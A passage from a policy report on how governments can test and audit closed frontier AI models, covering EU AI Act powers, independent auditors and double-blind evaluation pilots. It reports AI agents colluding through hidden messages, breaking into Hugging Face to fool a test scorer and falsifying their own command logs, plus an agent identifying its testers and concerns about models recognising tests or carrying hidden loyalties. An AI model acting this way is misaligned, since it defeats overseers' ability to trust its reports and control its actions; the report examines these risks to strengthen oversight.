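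The next OpenAI release gives some evidence that the reversal was real. Between 10 and 13 November, before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, UK AISI ran hacking tests on it with the cyber safeguards off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI's access began at least a week before the public launch, although it did not publish its report until 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

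The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that OpenAI resumed early access but doesn't establish that Anthropic did. It covers only OpenAI models, though the institute expects to test other companies' models in future.

Four days is also short for tests of this kind, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into the simulated network. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they have time for only a few rounds if a surprising result leads them to change the scenario and try again. The institute may have had longer for its alignment tests, which appear separately in the system card.

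Exclusion from pre-launch testing does less harm if the model later goes on sale. Claude Opus 5.5 was publicly available from 22 September, and UK AISI later included it in its experiments on replayed attacks. With a model like this, exclusion means that the institute loses the chance to get a fault corrected before launch and ministries wait longer for its findings. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved organisations, so the institute could not simply buy access after the launch.

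### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence of steps through which the Office can escalate.

| Article | What the Commission or its AI Office can do | Access this gives |
|---|---|---|
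| 91 | Demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance records | Outside-the-box |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Black-box at least, and possibly more |
| 93 | Require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

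The power to demand documents may be as useful for assessing alignment as the power to test, since querying a model doesn't show auditors how the provider trained it. Article 91 covers some of these documents, but a summary of the training data is much less useful for finding planted examples than the data itself.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out how an evaluation works. The AI Office first consults the Board, a body of representatives from the member states. It can then evaluate a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or if it is investigating systemic risks across the Union, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal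 tests and safeguards. Its formal request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

The Commission can ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This is more than an ordinary customer gets, but the wording does not mention weights. Source code, the software that trains or runs a model, reveals little about what the model learned. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include running its own analyses on the weights while they stay on the provider's machines. A provider that disagreed might go to court.

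Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts, which are more detailed rules, on how evaluations work and how it selects independent experts. The article itself does not specify how long testers keep their access, whether they may retrain the model, or whether the provider may record their prompts. If the implementing acts don't cover these points either, each evaluation could begin with a negotiation over terms, as voluntary evaluations do.

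Even with good rules, the Article 92 power is of limited use to a ministry that wants assurance. Only the Commission can use it. The grounds for using it concern compliance and systemic risk, and a gradual decline in how well a service handles Estonian benefit letters would probably meet neither. Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to share its findings with the governments that use the model. The Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model like Mythos 5.1 if only American organisations can use it.

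A fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, by Christoph's estimate. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. But the strongest measure, withdrawing a model from the market, would also take it away from the European ministries that use it, so the threat becomes less credible the more they depend on the model. The powers also can't resolve a direct conflict with American law. If American law forbade a provider to give foreigners access and the EU demanded it, the provider would have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market.

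Staffing is a more immediate constraint. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Appointing outside experts could help, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

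The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly enforcement is likely to move. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining its powers, and then against other companies, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings can still change how companies behave. Christoph reports that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings.

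### How ENISA got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to get access to these two models, but access to one took much longer than access to the other. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the European Parliament that by early May the office had held talks with Anthropic but had not obtained access. Thirty members of the Parliament called for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing, citing short notice.

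OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model that same month and began contacting member states, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if it needed it, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

In June, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. The talks then turned to arrangements for "secure access" on the European side, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. So ENISA, as well as Anthropic, had conditions to meet. A provider that lets outsiders use a powerful hacking tool has good reason to ask how they will protect it. The American export restrictions then intervened. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to effective access, according to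 MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around 10 September, about three months after Anthropic released it in June. The wait is often given as five months, which counts from April, when Anthropic announced the earlier Mythos Preview. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had launched its successor, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still did not have. When testing began, ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September.

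| Tester and model | When testing or access began | Safeguards during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 22 days before release | Several configurations, from none to full |
| UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra (hacking tests) | 7 days before release | Cyber safeguards off |
| ENISA, GPT-6 Astra | About a week after release | No public information |
| ENISA, Mythos 5 | About three months after release | No public information |

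Little evidence supports The Next Web's description of ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was designed to create. The access followed months of negotiation, and the Commission did not say whether pressure had produced the agreement. Article 92 empowers the Commission and its AI Office, not ENISA, to demand access. The new powers may still have helped, since Anthropic gave ENISA access within six weeks of their taking effect. But the US government had also eased its export restrictions in July, removing an obstacle that EU law could not affect.

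Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, which limits what anyone can learn from the results. If the safeguards are off, the findings will also be relevant to Fable 5, which has the same weights. Whatever the configuration, ENISA's interest is cybersecurity, and testing how well a model finds security flaws does not establish whether it pursues the goals its users intend. Long hacking exercises can still reveal misbehaviour, as UK AISI's have.

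### What other governments can do

India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore have official AI safety institutes, but they have neither UK AISI's record of early access nor the EU's power to impose fines on this scale. They could test models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes from Japan, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU, among others. Christoph writes that it is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation.

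The network's joint exercises have needed little special access. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. A later exercise tested two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third, on AI agents, also included some closed models but used tasks from public benchmarks. These exercises help institutes check whether they get the same result from the same test, and develop tests in languages that American companies may neglect. They show much less about a closed model that a ministry is using now.

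A government can also approach a provider directly. OpenAI's offers to the Commission and to member states suggest that some providers see an advantage in this, and a large contract would give a government some bargaining power. British and European experience suggests that an agreement should cover when access begins, which configurations are available with safeguards on and off, whether the full reasoning is visible, and the right to publish without the provider's approval. The government should also expect questions about its own security, as ENISA faced, and a small institute may find those hard to answer. Such an agreement would not protect it from a US government decision. The UK lost early access in September after years of cooperation.

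An easier option is to ask an institute that already has access to run tests on the government's behalf. Singapore's institute, for example, could give UK AISI a set of Malay and Tamil scenarios to run during its next pre-release test. The provider would have to allow this, and Singapore would have to trust UK AISI's report of the results. But the extra scenarios would add little work for UK AISI, and the results would apply to Singapore's own uses of the model.

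Most governments will depend on published reports. To use one, a ministry has to compare the version, date and configuration in the report with the service it buys. For example, an Indian ministry could learn from UK AISI's December report that GPT-6.2 Astra is very capable at hacking when its safeguards are off, so the ministry should be careful about giving the model access to its systems. It would learn almost nothing about how well the model works in Hindi, which it can test with an ordinary account.

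For some questions, a government can test an open model while it waits for access to a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute found that the hacking abilities of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. ENISA waited about as long for a Mythos model. Because models from different companies tend to acquire similar abilities, a government that mainly wants to know what kind of attack its networks may soon face could learn a good deal by running open models on its own machines, without asking a provider or another government. Such tests would not reveal a closed model's hidden objectives, which depend on how its developer trained it.

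## How far can a government rely on an outside auditor?

Official testers mostly study a model's answers and its written reasoning. An outside auditor, an independent organisation that a provider lets in to check its claims, may also see how the provider trained the model, what the provider's own tests found and what its managers decided. A government could rely on an auditor's findings if it has no testing institute or if a provider has turned its institute away. The value of those findings depends on what the provider showed the auditor and what it let the auditor publish.

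### What an auditor can examine

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff, and figures on how the company divides its computing power, none of which an API customer can access. Training records can show what behaviour the company rewarded and who could change the data. Logs can show what a model did inside the company, even if that model never goes on sale. Minutes and interviews can show whether someone raised a problem before a release and how managers responded.

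METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used evidence of this kind in October 2025 to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

This access can change what a reader would conclude. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. Readers of the public version could not have known that the company's own estimate was so close to doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk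 from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe the differences with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
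| AAL-1 | Largely the information the company provides | Mostly how one particular system behaves |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The same with more confidence, though the company could still have deceived the auditor |
| AAL-4 | No assumption that the company is honest about anything important | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

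When Brundage and colleagues published the scale in January 2026, they placed the best existing audits at AAL-1. Most outside assessments used only public information and public products. Auditors who saw more did so under individual contracts, and developers heavily influenced the timing, scope and publication of their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

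Only AAL-4 rules out serious deception, because at every lower level the auditor has to trust some evidence that the company selected. Suppose an auditor asks for the records of every training run and receives 400 files. It can check whether the files contradict one another, but it cannot tell from them whether the company left any out. For that, the auditor needs a source that the company cannot edit, such as a reliable count of the computation done on the company's chips. It would need an equally independent check on test results, logs and anything else that could change its conclusion.

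Even AAL-4 covers only deception by the company. A model that had misled its own developers could mislead the auditor too. The auditing games described earlier also suggest that an auditor could miss a loyalty that appears in only a few situations.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

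About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The outside researchers received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, so they could study why the agents acted as well as what they did. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The researchers concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

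The researchers worked under narrow terms, spending six days on OpenAI's premises and answering seven agreed questions. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. Goyal and colleagues add that they could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private report contained more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

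The quality of the evidence also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The original plan was a single two-day visit. After the researchers asked how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied more complete data. A less willing company could have stopped after the first visit.

In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the log of their own commands, though only on a small scale. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the model, as well as the company, has tampered with the evidence. The researchers also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

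METR acknowledges a conflict of interest. It wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The report is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but a ministry that uses OpenAI's models would also want to know whether the fixes work, which the researchers had no mandate to check.

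### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further by letting evaluators work inside the company for longer periods. On 18 September 2026, it announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff directly. Anthropic says no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

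METR's engagement has produced more published evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

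In mid-October, Anthropic announced that a METR team now had employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto the team's conclusions, but it can still require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

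This engagement is the best candidate for an audit beyond AAL-1. It lasted eleven weeks, drew on a large amount of private information and covered the company as well as its models, which fits the outline of AAL-2. But it concerned the pace of AI research. METR did not try to establish whether Claude has hidden objectives or whether the service customers use stays the same, so the engagement gives a buying government little assurance on either point. It was also well short of AAL-4, because METR worked with what Anthropic gave it.

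*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to act as a check on Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a building that hosts some AI company employees.

METR's record is some evidence against the concern that an auditor will only try to please its host. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and publicly found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. The concern about authority is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it.

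### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

European rules make outside evaluation less dependent on a company's goodwill. Providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's rules on outside evaluators apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and loss of human control.

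Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model for these risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code allows two exceptions. A provider may skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

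The first exception lets a provider release an update with no new outside evaluation if it treats the update as similar to the previous version. This could matter a great deal to a ministry that worries about updates. The Code sets conditions for the comparison, but the provider makes it, and a small change in behaviour that harms one ministry's work might not affect any systemic risk.

Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access after release. The access covers the most capable version of the model, its full reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Providers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who publish findings in good faith. Evaluators therefore get better terms than ordinary customers, but the provider need not give them access to its weights,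 since API access can be enough.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to their models. Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and computing infrastructure, against seven security risks. An evaluator might steal the model or use its outputs to reconstruct its abilities. Someone might manipulate the model, bypass its safeguards or accidentally expose secrets. Attackers might steal the evaluator's login details, or access might remain open after the evaluation ends.

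Attackers have targeted at least one auditor. In March 2026, they stole one of METR's API keys and used up a substantial amount of credit, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The stolen key gave access only to public models, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have been far more dangerous.

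Those who favour audits usually reply that security risks call for controls and do not justify refusing access. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access each test needs and ending it on a fixed date. They assign some safeguards to the developer and others to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and specialists who test their computer security. Some of the risks also exist without auditors, because ordinary API customers can try to copy a model's abilities or get round its safeguards.

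This reply is convincing for most records and tests, but less so for the weights, because a company cannot undo their theft. The RUSI matrix is a sensible starting point for negotiations, but it does not cover government testers. Google also supported the project, and staff from AI companies took part in the workshops. A ministry should also ask which kind of harm a restriction is meant to prevent. Anthropic's redactions in November were meant to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate commercial interest but a different aim from keeping a dangerous model away from criminals.

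Even with better access, an auditor would have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), who took part in the investigation at OpenAI, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes further than the science supports. An auditor of alignment has no agreed rules like those an accountant uses to check a balance sheet and still has to decide what would count as a pass, so two competent auditors could examine the same records and disagree.

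### Who pays the auditor

METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits on the Hugging Face investigation. METR's funding update of August 2026 reports about $71 million in other funding commitments over six months. Losing one company's credits would therefore probably not threaten METR's survival, but losing access to models would stop much of its work.

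Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation as well as in keeping the contract. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. It has also said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

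Governments that buy access to models could help create that funding. Several could pay into a common fund and choose the auditor together, which would stop a provider from shopping around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between audit work and the industry. A government can ask for these disclosures before any fund exists.

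### Who may read the full report

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. A foreign ministry would usually not get the full report. Under the EU's Code, providers send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office, which does not have to pass them to the ministries that use the model.

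If a ministry can't read the full report, it can still ask the auditor whether the provider refused any request for evidence, whether any conclusion depends on redacted material, and whether the auditor changed a conclusion after the provider commented on a draft. METR already answers the second question in its redaction statements. A short signed answer to all three would reveal few commercial secrets and help the ministry judge the summary.

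A confidentiality agreement can protect a provider's trade secrets, but an auditor who handles state secrets needs a security clearance. Testing the model on a ministry's classified documents requires clearance from that ministry's government. If the provider's files contain classified results from its home government's tests, the auditor may need that government's clearance too. Allies can agree to recognise each other's clearances, but many buying governments have no such agreement with the provider's home state.

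Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) advises American agencies to begin testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, in low-stakes, unclassified settings. They would then repeat the tests with more realistic data in more sensitive settings and compare the results with failure rates fixed in advance. A foreign ministry could give the unclassified tests to an outside auditor and have its own cleared officials run the rest.

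### How soon a report goes out of date

METR published its conclusion about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it applied to. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The conclusion may still have been correct about the older models, but a ministry that had switched to a newer one could not assume it applied to that model.

GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If updates arrive at random at that rate, the chance that the model changes before an eleven-week audit ends is 1 − e^(−11/10), or roughly two in three.

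Some findings last longer than others. If an auditor establishes that nobody tampered with the training data for a particular version, that remains true of that version, although the customer still needs evidence that the same version is answering its requests. Findings about a company's management also tend to stay valid for a long time, but a new filter could overnight invalidate a finding about how often the service wrongly refuses requests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep audits with new reviews after major releases or incidents and with continuous automatic monitoring. A ministry's own daily and monthly checks could supply part of that monitoring. If a check raised an alarm, the ministry would ask the auditor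 whether the finding still applies.

### Who would look for loyalty to the home government?

An honest, well-paid auditor may still have no reason to look for what a foreign buyer fears most. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes this argument about the US government's own use of AI. Official American testers have a strong incentive to find a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but they belong to the executive branch, which has no such incentive to look for a model that favours itself. The same branch awards contracts to AI companies, grants export licences for the chips they need and enforces competition law, so a company might adapt its model to the government's preferences without being ordered to.

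The foundation proposes a separate evaluator that would report to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. This could protect Americans from a president who wanted a model loyal to him, but it would do less for a foreign ministry. The evaluator would test whether a model was loyal to American law and the Constitution, so a model that quietly favoured American interests in a trade negotiation with Estonia might pass.

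The argument is about motives and is not evidence that a planted loyalty exists. Private auditors also have different incentives from officials, since exposing such a loyalty would greatly improve their reputation. But METR is an American organisation, subject to the same government as the companies it examines, even though it works with the UK's institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

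A buying government that takes this risk seriously should want at least one auditor from outside the provider's home country, with a mandate to test the model for national loyalty. The government could supply scenarios in which the two countries' interests conflict, and ask the auditor to check the training records for signs of planted examples. The provider would have to agree, and its home government might object. In September 2026 the White House asked for new models to be kept from British testers, so no foreign auditor can count on access.

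## Can tests be run without either side seeing the other's secrets?

To test a closed model, someone has to bring the questions and the weights together on one machine, and each side has reasons to keep its part secret. The weights cost the provider a great deal of money, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. The provider also has to consider that a foreign government's tester might steal them. Hurel and colleagues list exploitation by state-sponsored actors among the risks of outside access. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a set of test questions private.

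The government's questions can be as sensitive as the weights. A set of scenarios about a fisheries negotiation could reveal which concession the ministry most wants to hide. A hacking test might draw on classified knowledge of a weakness in the state's own networks. Even a harmless question loses value as a test once the provider has a copy, because the provider may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models as strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of them. A provider can promise not to log the questions, but the government has to take that promise on trust.

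### Four places to run a test

| Where the test runs | Who controls the machine | Who can see the prompts | Who can see the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's ordinary API | Provider | Tester and provider | Provider |
| The provider's premises | Provider | Tester and, in practice, provider | Provider; the tester may be able to analyse them but not copy them |
| A neutral host with protected hardware | The host, running software that both sides approve | Tester | Provider |
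| A sealed copy in the government's data centre | The government controls the building and the power; the provider controls the software | Government, if the machine is really disconnected | Provider, but nobody on site |

Work on the provider's premises, like METR's investigation at OpenAI, can reveal the most about a model, but the tester has to assume that the provider can read every question. A government could still use this kind of testing for questions that reveal nothing about its own affairs. Apollo Research also wants to test versions of a model saved during training, because a tendency to scheme might appear midway and disappear from view before release. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Apollo would protect the developer's secrets by working on the developer's machines and limiting what data can leave them.

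### A sealed copy in the government's own building

Several American companies sell something close to a sealed copy. Meinhardt and colleagues describe disconnected clouds from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that run in secure facilities under local staff with security clearances, and mostly serve defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

Google's version can include its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini running on dedicated hardware that Google manages and connects to the customer's local network. Cirrascale, which sells the service, also offers it fully air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. The difference matters greatly to a government with secret tests, because Google might be able to read the prompts on a machine it manages over a connection.

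The customer can inspect its own use of the system but not the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), customers get audit logs and detailed access controls. The news article *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that nobody, including the customer, can extract or inspect the weights. It quotes a seller as saying that a machine shuts down and marks itself if someone tampers with it, and must then go back to the supplier. The article also reports that the machine must reconnect briefly over a private channel to receive a new version of Gemini.

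An air-gapped copy would still solve several of a ministry's problems. The ministry could test it in secret and reuse the same questions for years. The provider could not switch models between updates, and because it would see neither the tests nor the real work, it could not treat them differently. If the contract let the ministry choose when to update, it could also test each new version before its staff used it.

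But the ministry would still have only black-box access. A backdoor trigger in a tender document would work as well on a sealed copy of the model as through an API, although the sealed copy could not send anything out of the building by itself. Test results from the sealed copy would also not apply to the API service that other ministries use. Meinhardt and colleagues add that it is unclear how disconnected some of these clouds are, and whether their suppliers could still shut them down.

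### When the provider knows who is testing

With an ordinary API, the provider can see which account sent each request, so it could send a known government tester's requests to a better-behaved system than the one everyone else uses.

The car industry provides a precedent. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found a large gap between test and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

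An API provider could cheat on a test more easily than a carmaker could. Volkswagen had to put its software in every car, where investigators could later find it, but a provider could reroute requests on its own servers during the test and switch back afterward. AI companies have already chosen which version to show an examiner. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Trask and colleagues describe this as testing many versions and publishing the top scorer. Picking the best of many entries inflates a score, but secretly giving a government's testers a different system from the one the company deploys would be a much more serious deception.

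A tester who uses an account in another name may still be recognised. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A provider could find the same clues if the model behind such an agent runs on its servers, because whatever the agent reads passes through the API.

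### Sending the same questions from two accounts

A government can check whether a provider gives its known testing account special treatment by sending the same prompts from that account and from accounts that look ordinary. Suppose a ministry asks several consultancies to send 1,000 prompts between them, and sends each prompt from its own testing account a few seconds later. The ordinary account goes first so that the provider has not yet seen the prompt from a known tester. All the accounts use the same settings, and the grader does not know which account each answer came from.

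Most prompts will get the same grade by both routes, and these give no evidence of favouritism. Suppose the grades differ on 40 prompts, and a consultancy got the worse answer on 30 of them and the ministry on the other ten. If the provider treated the accounts alike, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 30 going against the consultancies would be about one in 900. A statistical comparison of the full answers, like those used to detect a changed model, could also pick up differences too small to affect the grades.

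A difference between the official tester's results and those from ordinary accounts would not prove cheating, because the tester may have an agreement that switches filters off, and a new account may face extra security checks. The ministry should also compare two of the ordinary accounts to see how much the service varies between customers for innocent reasons.

If the comparison finds no difference, there are several ways it could have missed special treatment:

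- **The provider links the accounts.** The ordinary accounts might share a payment method or a network address with the government. The provider could also notice that one account's questions always turn up in another a few seconds later. The ministry can avoid this by giving each account different prompts, drawn at random from the same pool, but it then loses the advantage of exact pairs. To detect a failure rate of 3% on ordinary accounts against 1% on the known one, it would need about 765 prompts for each, using the earlier formula for wrongful refusals.
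- **The special treatment targets the ministry's real work.** If a provider gave slanted answers only to the ministry's negotiators, neither the testing account nor the consultancies would see them. The comparison should therefore include the account that the negotiators use.
- **The model recognises the test.** It would then behave well whichever account sent the prompt. Volkswagen's software worked like this, because it recognised the test and not the inspector. The ministry's nearest equivalent to a road test is to resend past requests.
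- **Ordinary accounts do not exist.** When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, a foreign government had no anonymous way in.

### Pilots with real and stand-in secrets

A tester using ordinary accounts can hide that a test is taking place, but the provider still receives the questions. A few pilots have tried to keep the questions secret too by processing both sides' material in an enclave, a protected part of a machine whose memory the operator should not be able to read.

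*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on private data, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud.

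A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code. The real files went into the enclave over an encrypted channel, and only the researcher received the result. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

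The test involved no real secrets from either side. The two sides spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. The protection also had a gap, because the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a provider would want to hide.

The first trial with real secrets came in 2026, when Google let two outside testers examine Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, in an enclave on Google's own cloud. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's official institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. Singapore's test is the closest published precedent for a government buyer, because a state tested a foreign company's closed model without handing over its questions.

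Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the answers either. According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so the public learned only about the method.

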